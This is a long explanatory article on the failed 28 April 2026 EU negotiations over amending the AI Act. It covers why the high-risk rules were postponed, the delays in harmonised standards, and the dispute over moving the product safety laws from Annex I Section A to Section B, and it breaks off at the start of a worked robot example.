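# The failed EU negotiations of 28 April 2026 on changing the AI Act

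## What was being negotiated on 28 April 2026?

On 28 April 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the governments of the EU's member states failed to agree on changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The talks began at 11:00 GMT and lasted twelve hours (Foo, 2026, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, Reuters). Both sides already wanted to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They disagreed about whether AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery or medical devices, should be largely exempt from the Act. They reached a deal in the next round, on 7 May, after nine hours, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*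 (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

### The AI Act and its tiers of risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds companies and public authorities in every member state without needing national laws to implement it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. How strictly it regulates an AI system depends mostly on what people use the system for. The Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk.

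At the top are practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The Act of 2024 contained eight such bans, and the 2026 amendments added a ninth, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Below the bans come high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet a long list of requirements. A lighter tier mainly requires openness. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. All other systems can go on the market without any such requirements. The European Commission (2025) put their share at 85% in its answers to frequent questions, though that estimate dates from the drafting of the original proposal, before ChatGPT existed.

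General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, are outside this pyramid. The timeline *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, explains that Parliament and the member states added a chapter on these models while negotiating the original Act, and that the chapter regulates them by their capabilities. The talks of April 2026 were mainly about high-risk systems.

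### Two routes into the high-risk tier

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists areas where decisions by software can seriously affect people's lives, namely biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Common examples are software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can lead to a loan being refused. The provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) may conclude that a system in a listed area is exempt because it poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that judgement. Systems that profile individuals are never exempt.

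The other route runs through product law. Article 6(1), which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces, sets two conditions, and a system is high-risk only if it meets both:

- The system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I.
- That product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale.

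The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Software that stops the robot's instruments from straying outside the planned area would be a safety component, and EU law on medical devices would normally require an outside check of such a robot. The software is then high-risk even though Annex III has no entry for surgery. Annex I consists of two lists of product laws, with very different consequences for manufacturers, and on 28 April the negotiators disagreed about which laws belonged on which list.

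Both routes lead to the same duties, except in sectors such as civil aviation, where the product law governs. Most of these duties fall on the provider. In outline, the provider of the CV-sorting program must run a risk management process for as long as the program is on the market, to find and reduce the ways it could harm applicants. The data governance rules in Article 10 cover training, validation and testing data, as the law firm CMS points out. They matter here because a program that learned from a firm's past hires may have learned the firm's past prejudices too. The provider must also write technical documentation from which an authority can judge the system, and build in automatic logs. Human oversight means that a recruiter must be able to understand the program's limits and overrule its ranking. The program must also meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and the provider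 must have a quality management system and enter the program in an EU database.

Before the program goes on sale, its provider has to show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to do such checks. For AI in a product, the AI assessment is part of the one the product must already pass, and much of the later argument was about how well the two fit together.

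After selling a system, providers must still collect data on how it performs and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died, under Articles 72 and 73 in ETO AGORA's copy of the Act.

### The original calendar

The Act phased in these rules over three years under Article 113, which Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces as enacted.

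| Date | Rules that apply from then on, under the Act of 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models; notified bodies; supervisory authorities; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex I |

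By 28 April 2026 the first two stages were in effect and the third was 96 days away. The third stage, in August, would apply to providers of Annex III systems such as recruitment software, and Parliament and the member states agreed that these providers should get more time. The negotiations failed over AI in products, even though the manufacturers of those products still had more than fifteen months under the original dates.

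### The package of November 2025, and the other omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing this calendar as part of a digital omnibus. An omnibus is a bill, or a set of bills, that amends several existing EU laws at once. The Commission put forward ten omnibus packages between February 2025 and June 2026, on subjects from agriculture to defence, according to a Council press release republished in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The digital omnibus was the seventh. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the whole package, not just the AI part, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

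The package contained two omnibus bills and a proposal for digital "business wallets" that companies could use to sign and exchange documents. The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act. In the Commission's version, companies would not have had to follow the high-risk rules until technical standards and other support were ready, which could give them up to 16 more months. The bill also covered minor matters, including staff training in AI, the marking of AI-generated content and relief for smaller companies.

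The data omnibus is a separate bill. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and to let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" when they use personal data to train AI, under certain conditions. The bill would also rewrite the rules on cookies and merge several laws on data sharing into one. Parliament's committees on industry and on civil liberties share responsibility for it. The member states did not settle their position until 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They had not yet begun negotiating with Parliament the next day, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

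The negotiations on 28 April did not cover the GDPR, although a reader of the news could easily have thought they did. Foo's report describes the changes to the AI Act as part of a Digital Omnibus that also includes the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the Data Act, which is true of the November package but not of the text being negotiated that day. The name adds to the confusion, because Agence Europe called the agreement of 7 May a deal on the "Digital Omnibus", while Markeviciute (2026), in *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, used the name three days later for the data bill alone.

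### How the EU amends a law

Only the Commission could propose the amendments, but they could become law only if the European Parliament and the Council approved an identical text. EU citizens elect the members of Parliament, while the Council consists of ministers from the member states' governments. Each body begins by adopting a mandate, its own version of the bill. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. In Parliament, the bill went through committee first, and the full chamber adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

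Representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission then look for a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. They work from a table that sets the Commission's proposal and the two mandates side by side. For the AI omnibus, the table was roughly 170 pages long, writes Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, in an article for Conventus Law. The mandates bind negotiators politically, since a negotiator who strays too far from one may lose the vote afterwards. Negotiators can close individual points only provisionally, because the working rule is that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Belitz notes that this is why the agreement on postponement could not stand by itself at the second political trilogue on the bill, held on 28 April.

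A deal in trilogue is not yet law. After 7 May, lawyers and linguists had to revise the text. The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, as Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, on 24 July. It entered into force three days after publication instead of the usual twenty, "as a matter of urgency" according to its recitals.

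It took 81 days to get from the deal to entry into force. At that pace, after missing 28 April, negotiators had until about 13 May to reach a deal if the new dates were to replace the old ones in time. The institutions could perhaps have sped up the later steps, but a second failure would have left them little time.

### The negotiators

Parliament had two chief negotiators, called co-rapporteurs, because it had given the bill to two committees. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), acted for the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew, acted for the committee on civil liberties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes them defending the finished law in rather different terms in the debate before the final vote. Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the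 pause button on the AI Act". McNamara spoke of legal certainty and of preserving the Act's architecture, and described the concession on machinery as limited.

The Council negotiates through its presidency, which passes from one member state to another every six months. Cyprus, which held it until 30 June 2026, wanted to conclude the negotiations before Ireland took over. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, spoke for the presidency when negotiators reached a deal in May, as Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026) reported. The presidency needs the support of a sufficient majority of the other governments for whatever it accepts.

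The responsible commissioner was Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. She had presented the two omnibus bills in November with her fellow commissioners Valdis Dombrovskis and Michael McGrath, according to Europe.Table's *Omnibus package on AI and data* (2025). The Commission has no vote on the final text, but it takes part in the trilogues and helps draft compromises.

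The three parties had little left to discuss about when the high-risk rules would start to apply. Parliament and Council had both dropped the Commission's idea of tying the start to the arrival of standards, and their mandates set the same fixed dates. Annex III systems would have to comply from 2 December 2027, and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

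## Why did both sides want to postpone the high-risk rules?

The AI Act gave companies two years to prepare for the first high-risk rules, on the assumption that by August 2026 they would have technical standards to work from and national authorities to supervise them, but both were late. The recitals of the amending regulation cite these delays as the reason for the postponement and state that the extra costs would have been too high to justify keeping the original date.

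### Late standards

The Act words its requirements in general terms. Under Article 10, for example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that develops a CV-sorting program still has to work out which groups of applicants its data should cover, how to measure errors and how many errors are too many. EU product law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's 2025 standardisation request, the law presumes that a system that follows a harmonised standard meets whichever requirements in Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers.

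After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if the two match, cites it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers can follow the standard before then, but they gain this presumption only once it is cited.

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write the AI standards through a shared body, Joint Technical Committee 21. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the timeline from Parliament's research service.

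In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that a small group of experts already active in the committee should finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also cut the number of stages before publication, and CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. When the committee met in Copenhagen a month later, the Commission was still pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls the "long-overdue standards".

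Even the accelerated schedule was too slow to meet the date in the Act. The last quarter of 2026 begins on 1 October, two months after the rules for recruitment and credit-scoring systems were due to apply, and the Commission's review would add more time.

### Late authorities and late guidance

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that supervise the market and those that approve notified bodies, the organisations that assess conformity. More than three months later, the European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), still listed delays in designating both the authorities and the notified bodies. The first delay helps cause the second, because a state without the right authority has nobody to approve a notified body.

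The Commission was behind too. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. These were still a draft on 17 June, when the law firm Arthur Cox published a note on them (*EU AI Act*, 2026). So about six weeks before the original deadline, a company with a borderline product could still be unsure whether the rules applied to it. The November 2025 proposal lists a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, including some on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

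### What a provider can do without standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Companies "can" use them to help them comply, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials. So the company with the CV-sorting program could have complied in August 2026 without them. It would have chosen its own tests, perhaps borrowing from international standards, and explained in its technical documentation how the results satisfied each article. Providers of such programs do the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody else would have had to approve the program before it went on sale.

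But the company could not have relied on the presumption. If an authority had later decided that the training data contained too few older applicants, the company would have had to defend a method that no European body had endorsed. An authority in another country might have judged the same method differently, and the company might have had to repeat the work once the standard came out.

Providers of biometric systems were in a harder position. Article 43 lets them assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. The recitals of the 2026 regulation say both were late. Without them, a provider generally needs an assessment by a notified body designated under the Act. A provider that met every requirement could therefore still have had to wait for a designated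 body to confirm it.

The Commission estimated that a later timeline would save €68 million to €204 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). This is less than the €222.75 million it expected companies to save by no longer having to train staff in AI. The estimate is also rough, since the high figure is three times the low one. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no real policy options to compare.

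### The Commission's moveable date

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the rules to the arrival of standards. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a note by the Danish presidency, which chaired the Council's first discussion of the bill, the mechanism would have worked as follows:

1. The Commission adopts a decision that adequate support for compliance is available, such as harmonised standards or guidelines.
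2. The rules for Annex III systems apply six months after that decision, and the rules for Annex I systems twelve months after it.
3. If there is no decision, or if it comes too late to make a difference, the Annex III rules start on 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the Annex I rules by 2 August 2028.

The start dates would have depended on the date of the decision, as these examples show.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules apply from | Annex I rules apply from |
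|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027, because six months would run to 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Only a decision before 2 June 2027 could have brought the Annex III rules forward. The mechanism would have spared people from waiting for protection longer than the standards required, but it would have made planning difficult. If the CV-sorting company had been preparing for December 2027, a decision on 1 February 2027 would have brought its deadline forward by four months and given it six months' notice. The Commission would also have been partly judging its own work, since it writes the guidelines.

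### Why Council and Parliament fixed the dates

In December 2025 the Danish presidency offered the governments the options of accepting the Commission's mechanism, giving member states a stronger role in judging whether the support was adequate, or choosing a timeline that did not depend on support measures. By February several governments had objected that the Commission's power to start the rules early would create legal uncertainty, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Austria wanted a fixed timetable. Greece suggested December 2027 for all high-risk AI, and the Czech Republic August 2028.

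Agence Europe reports that Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland favoured keeping "the original timetable", but it is unclear whether this means the dates in the Act or those in the Commission's proposal. It also reports unanimous support for letting the Commission start certain obligations early, which is hard to reconcile with the objections.

The Council's mandate of 13 March set fixed start dates for the high-risk rules, using the two latest dates possible under the Commission's draft. Parliament's two committees did the same on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament followed on 26 March. Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on its blog Inside Privacy (2026), attribute the change to both institutions' concern that the Commission's draft left companies unable to know when the rules would take effect.

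Niestadt shows that business groups had asked for different things. CCIA Europe, a technology association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, proposed the two fixed dates that Parliament and Council adopted. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to wait for standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place.

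Under fixed dates, the rules could start later than in the Commission's version or on the same day, but never earlier. This gave companies certainty but removed the chance of earlier protection for people affected by high-risk systems. Fixed dates did not help companies that mainly worried the standards would be late again, because the Commission's version had the same latest dates. In both versions, the Annex III rules would apply in December 2027 even if the standards were still missing.

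### The case against delay

Before the Commission published its proposal, NGOs and trade unions called in a public letter for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the EU's privacy laws. The consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory later criticised the delay specifically. On the day of the proposal, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier.

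Critics of the delay complain that it gives companies sixteen more months to sell, for example, a CV-sorting program without meeting the Act's requirements on biased data or human oversight. The delay also increases the number of systems that will stay outside the rules for much longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, one unit on the market is enough, so a company that lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 can go on selling the same version without any additional obligations. The 2024 Act makes an exception for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case.

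The EU's data protection authorities also raised this point in a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement, but expressed concern about the postponement in their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They asked Parliament and Council to consider keeping the original date for certain obligations, such as transparency, and to keep any delay as short as possible. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also questioned whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, and recalled that they had already objected in 2021 to exempting existing systems.

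Parliament and Council addressed the concern about certainty, but they did so by choosing the longest delay the Commission had proposed. Both mandates also postponed the high-risk requirements as a block, although they could have let duties that depend less on standards, such as giving customers clear instructions for use, apply first.

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, was more worried about the precedent. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that companies have learned to attack obligations they dislike just before those obligations take effect. In its account, companies first describe safeguards as burdens, then ask for "targeted" simplification, and then push for delays and exemptions. Lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, since the standards were late. But EDRi's warning is mostly about future deadlines, and the new dates give opponents of the rules another opportunity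 to attack them in 2027.

A delay is also unfair to companies that prepared on time. In the spring of 2026, as the trilogues began, A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* still advised businesses to plan for 2 August. A company that followed this advice had paid for tests and documentation while a competitor that waited had not, and the saving the Commission estimated presumably goes mostly to the competitor. The early work is still useful because the requirements will eventually apply, but the company may have to redo some of it when the standards arrive. Niestadt also notes that small and medium-sized firms in the Commission's consultation asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal changes.

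Supporters of the delay reply that starting on time would have protected people less than it seemed. Companies would have invented their own tests, some of them poor, and some countries might have had no authority to check them. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE called the longer timeline reasonable. The GDPR and the Act's bans also still protect people in the meantime. This is a good argument for waiting until there are standards and authorities, though it does less to justify a date that stays the same even if both are ready early.

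### Did the delay fix anything?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the postponement from the opposite direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved the deadlines but left most of those demands in place, so she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gained more time.

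Raposo and the EU's legislators disagree about the source of the burden. In the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the legislators attribute it to standards and authorities not being ready on time. If that is right, extra time is a sensible remedy. If the requirements themselves are too heavy, standards will only clarify how to comply with them. The Commission has conceded that several compliance costs could be higher than it estimated when it proposed the Act, but either explanation could account for that. Academics are also divided. Niestadt cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who see the Act as setting "guardrails, not barriers", and Luca Holst and colleagues, who find that some of its transparency requirements may affect innovation.

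One could reply to Raposo that the Omnibus did change the substance in places, most visibly for machinery, or that it was too early for a larger revision because no company had yet worked under the full high-risk rules with standards to follow. The second reply seems better to me for Annex III systems, whose requirements the Omnibus left largely unchanged.

### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, including how they document and control an AI system over its lifetime. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of the first building blocks, with others to follow on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's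 *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the original date had held, the high-risk rules would have applied for ten weeks before the first harmonised standard took legal effect.

The other standards, including those a provider needs most to test the system itself, were still in development when Parliament's research service updated its timeline on 21 October. The Commission's proposal treated six months as enough notice for Annex III systems. By that rough measure, the remaining standards would need to be cited by 2 June 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the rest by early March 2027.

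Some guidance will arrive late even if everyone keeps to the schedule. The 2026 regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should plan to monitor their systems after sale, only three months before the Annex III rules apply.

Pressure to finish quickly may also make it harder for outsiders to follow the work on standards. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The recitals of the 2026 regulation also make the Commission responsible for having standards and guidance ready in time. If they are not ready, the rules will still apply on the fixed dates unless Parliament and Council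 amend the Act again.

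## How does the AI Act treat AI built into products that already have safety rules?

Suppose a furniture factory uses a robot arm, and AI software stops the arm when a camera detects a person coming close. EU machinery law covered the safety of such robots long before the AI Act. The Act adds rules for the software, and how many of them apply depends on whether the machinery law is listed in Section A or Section B of the Act's Annex I. In April 2026 it was in Section A, so the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply on top of the machinery rules. Parliament wanted to move it and the eleven other product laws in Section A to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B.

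### When AI in a product counts as high-risk

The two conditions of Article 6(1) apply to both lists. The AI must be a safety component or itself a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment.

As the Act stood in April, a safety component was any component that either fulfilled a safety function or would endanger people's health and safety or property if it failed or malfunctioned. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, three weeks after the failed session, explain how to apply this definition.

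According to these guidelines, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a danger. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material are the evidence of that intention. The robot's vision system clearly qualifies, and the Commission gives almost the same example: software that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop.

A component can also qualify because of the harm its failure could cause, whatever its provider intended. AI that tunes the burner of a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only adjusts the heating to a family's habits is not a safety component, because a malfunction would at worst leave a room cold or raise the bill. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus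 on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 regulation kept the part of the definition about failure and added a sentence on what a safety function is. The new sentence matches the Commission's reading.

Some AI is itself a regulated product. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the older directive named in Section A, treats certain software as a product, and much diagnostic software is legally a medical device. AI sold separately from the product, such as the robot's vision system sold as an add-on or a software update, can also be high-risk.

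The condition about third-party assessment can be hard to apply. EU product laws mostly draw on a shared set of procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A the manufacturer checks its own product, while the other modules, or the combinations in which manufacturers use them, involve a notified body. But several laws, including those on machinery and toys, let manufacturers of certain riskier products use module A if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. A manufacturer could argue that the law does not "require" an outside check of such a product, and that its AI is therefore not high-risk.

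The Commission rejects this argument. In its view, manufacturers may choose their procedure, but that choice does not change the product's risk level under the law. It relies on a recital of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, in which Parliament and Council took this position on toys, and applies the same reasoning to machinery. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, calls this the "most operationally significant clarification" in the draft guidelines. The Commission's argument is strong for toys, because the legislators stated the rule themselves, but for machinery it relies on an analogy made in guidelines that would not bind a court even in their final form.

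The Commission expects most AI in thermostats, washing machines, refrigerators and televisions to fall outside Article 6(1), as well as AI that recommends music in a connected toy. The article's scope also depends on the scope of the product laws. If the EU extends the Machinery Regulation to a new kind of machine, AI in that machine can fall under Article 6(1) without any change to the AI Act.

### The two lists

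In April 2026 the lists in Annex I covered the following products:

- **Section A (twelve laws):** machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, and in-vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood.
- **Section B (eight laws):** civil aviation security, civil aviation, two- and three-wheel vehicles, agricultural vehicles, marine equipment, railways, and two laws on motor vehicles. The civil aviation entry covers only unmanned aircraft and their equipment, according to DATUREX, a German data protection firm that reproduces the original annex.

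The laws in Section A follow the New Legislative Framework, a template the EU has used for product rules since 2008. The AI Act has the same structure of general requirements, harmonised standards and conformity assessment, so its requirements can in principle be checked as part of the same assessment. Section B contains what the Commission calls "other" product legislation. Cars are one example: an authority must approve each type of vehicle under detailed technical rules before the manufacturer can sell it.

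DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies that campaigned for the move to Section B, plays down this difference. Its *Q&A* (2026), published on 9 April, argues that Section B already contains one law of the Section A type, on marine equipment, but a few lines later it lists marine equipment among the regimes that do *not* follow the New Legislative Framework. It argues more convincingly that both kinds of law require checks before sale and let the Commission update technical requirements without a new act of Parliament and Council.

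Parliament's proposal would not have changed the position of car safety rules, which were already in Section B. People may still think of "connected cars" as part of the dispute, perhaps because a car's wireless equipment can fall under the radio equipment law, which was in Section A.

### What applies under each list

Article 2(2) limits which parts of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, but sets no such limit for Section A. For Section B, it lists Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original Act, also contains a conditional exception for Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision.

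| Part of the AI Act | AI in a Section A product | AI in a Section B product |
|---|---|---|
| The high-risk test (Article 6(1)) | Applies | Applies |
| Requirements for the system, such as data quality and human oversight (Articles 8 to 15) | Apply directly, alongside the product law | Only through later rules under the product law |
| Duties of the provider and of the business using the system (including Articles 16, 17 and 26) | Apply | Do not apply |
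| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The product law's procedure, with the AI requirements added | Does not apply; the product law alone governs |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Apply | Do not apply |
| Regulatory sandboxes (Article 57) | Applies | Only once the product law includes the AI requirements |

So AI in a Section B product can be legally "high-risk" without being subject to any of the duties that normally come with that label. This limit applies only to high-risk AI. The Act's ordinary transparency rules still cover a dashboard chatbot that has no effect on a car's safety, because it is not high-risk. The 2026 regulation added a few articles, mainly on testing in real conditions, to the list that applies to Section B products, but kept the basic arrangement.

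### How the requirements are meant to reach a car

Articles 102 to 109 each amend one of the eight laws in Section B. They tell the Commission to take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when it later adopts rules under that law on AI safety components. For an AI system that makes a car brake for pedestrians, the process looks like this:

1. Under Article 6(1), the braking system is high-risk if it meets both conditions.
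2. Article 2(2) keeps Articles 8 to 15 from applying to the manufacturer directly.
3. At some point the Commission adopts technical rules for such systems under the law on motor vehicles. In doing so, it considers what the AI Act requires on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight.
4. The manufacturer follows the new vehicle rules, and the approval authority checks the car against them.

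The Act sets no deadline for step 3. The phrase "taking into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom to adapt a requirement to cars, or perhaps to leave it out if the vehicle rules already deal with the danger. The instruction covers only the requirements for the system itself, so it does not automatically bring in the AI Act's other duties, such as those for businesses that use high-risk AI.

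Until step 3 happens, the manufacturer has no duty under the AI Act to show that its training data included children, wheelchair users or people walking at night. The car still has to pass its normal safety approval, and an authority may well test whether it brakes for a dummy. How much the missing duty matters depends on how thoroughly the existing vehicle rules test the system.

### What Parliament proposed

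Parliament's position of 26 March would have deleted Section A and moved all its laws to Section B. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), a note for the medical device sector by a Portuguese institute, labels this change Amendment 44. The numbers in the committee report that the European Parliament (2026) published on 19 March are different. There, Amendment 81 deletes Section A and Amendment 82 adds its laws to Section B, while Amendment 44 removes the Commission's proposed rewording of the rules on conformity assessment. Whatever the number, Parliament's aim was to avoid what its draft recitals call overlapping requirements and unnecessary burdens. (Whether the overlap was a real burden is a separate question.)

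Moving the laws alone would have created the same gap for robots and medical devices as for cars. Parliament therefore added a clause to each of the twelve product laws, under which the "relevant" requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" of that product law. Under the machinery law, for instance, the AI Act's rule on training data would have counted as a safety rule. Parliament also wanted to let the Commission fill in the details through delegated acts, which supplement or amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. For high-risk AI, the Commission could not have gone beyond what the AI Act requires.

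This is much stronger than the existing arrangement for cars, where the Commission only has to take the requirements into account. A European source quoted in Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* (2026) nonetheless said that the move would exempt certain sectors from the high-risk rules. DIGITALEUROPE replied to such criticism that no product would be excluded and that all high-risk obligations would remain.

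Parliament's version of Article 2(2) would have removed the provider's duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 and the duties of the business that uses the system. Product laws have some duties of this kind, but they were not written with AI in mind. The text also has a clause that brings the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 back in, so "exempt" is not quite accurate. DIGITALEUROPE's claim that *all* the obligations would remain is also wrong, since the clause covers only those requirements.

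It is also unclear how quickly the clause would have worked. DIGITALEUROPE reports two warnings from the testing and certification industry. TÜV AI.Lab found that eleven of the twelve laws in Section A contain no requirements specific to AI, and the TIC Council, a trade association, feared a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE replies that the count describes the laws before the change. It also says that TÜV AI.Lab's timeline seems to be based on entirely new legislation, and that the Commission could use delegated acts, which are faster. It expects any extra delay beyond August 2028 to be "negligible".

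The deeming clause makes a total vacuum of five to ten years hard to believe, because on its face the clause needs no delegated act to take effect. Yet DIGITALEUROPE's own account assumes that the requirements arrive through such acts, and there are reasons to expect delay:

- The clause does not specify which requirements are "relevant" to, say, a lift. A manufacturer might reasonably wait for the Commission to decide.
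- Parliament's text allows the Commission to adopt the delegated acts but sets no deadline for them.
- Five of the twelve laws are directives, which governments have to turn into national law. For lifts, recreational craft, radio equipment, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, the clause would probably have had to go through that step in every member state.

Given how late the Commission's guidelines and the first standards were, "negligible" seems optimistic.

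Parliament also wanted to narrow the high-risk test. Under its wording, a safety component would count only if it was necessary for the product to comply with EU safety requirements. If a fence already makes the factory's robot arm safe enough to comply, the manufacturer could argue that the camera is an extra precaution and therefore not high-risk. People might still come to rely on the camera, for instance when they open the fence to clear a jam.

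In the law as adopted, only machinery left Section A, on terms that differ from Parliament's.

### The robot under each list

Under Section A, as the law stood in April 2026, the manufacturer of the robot would go through these steps once the rules applied:

1. **Classify the AI.** The vision system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The Machinery Regulation has a list of products that need stricter checks, and it includes safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. Assume that the vision system is one of them. It then meets both conditions and is high-risk.
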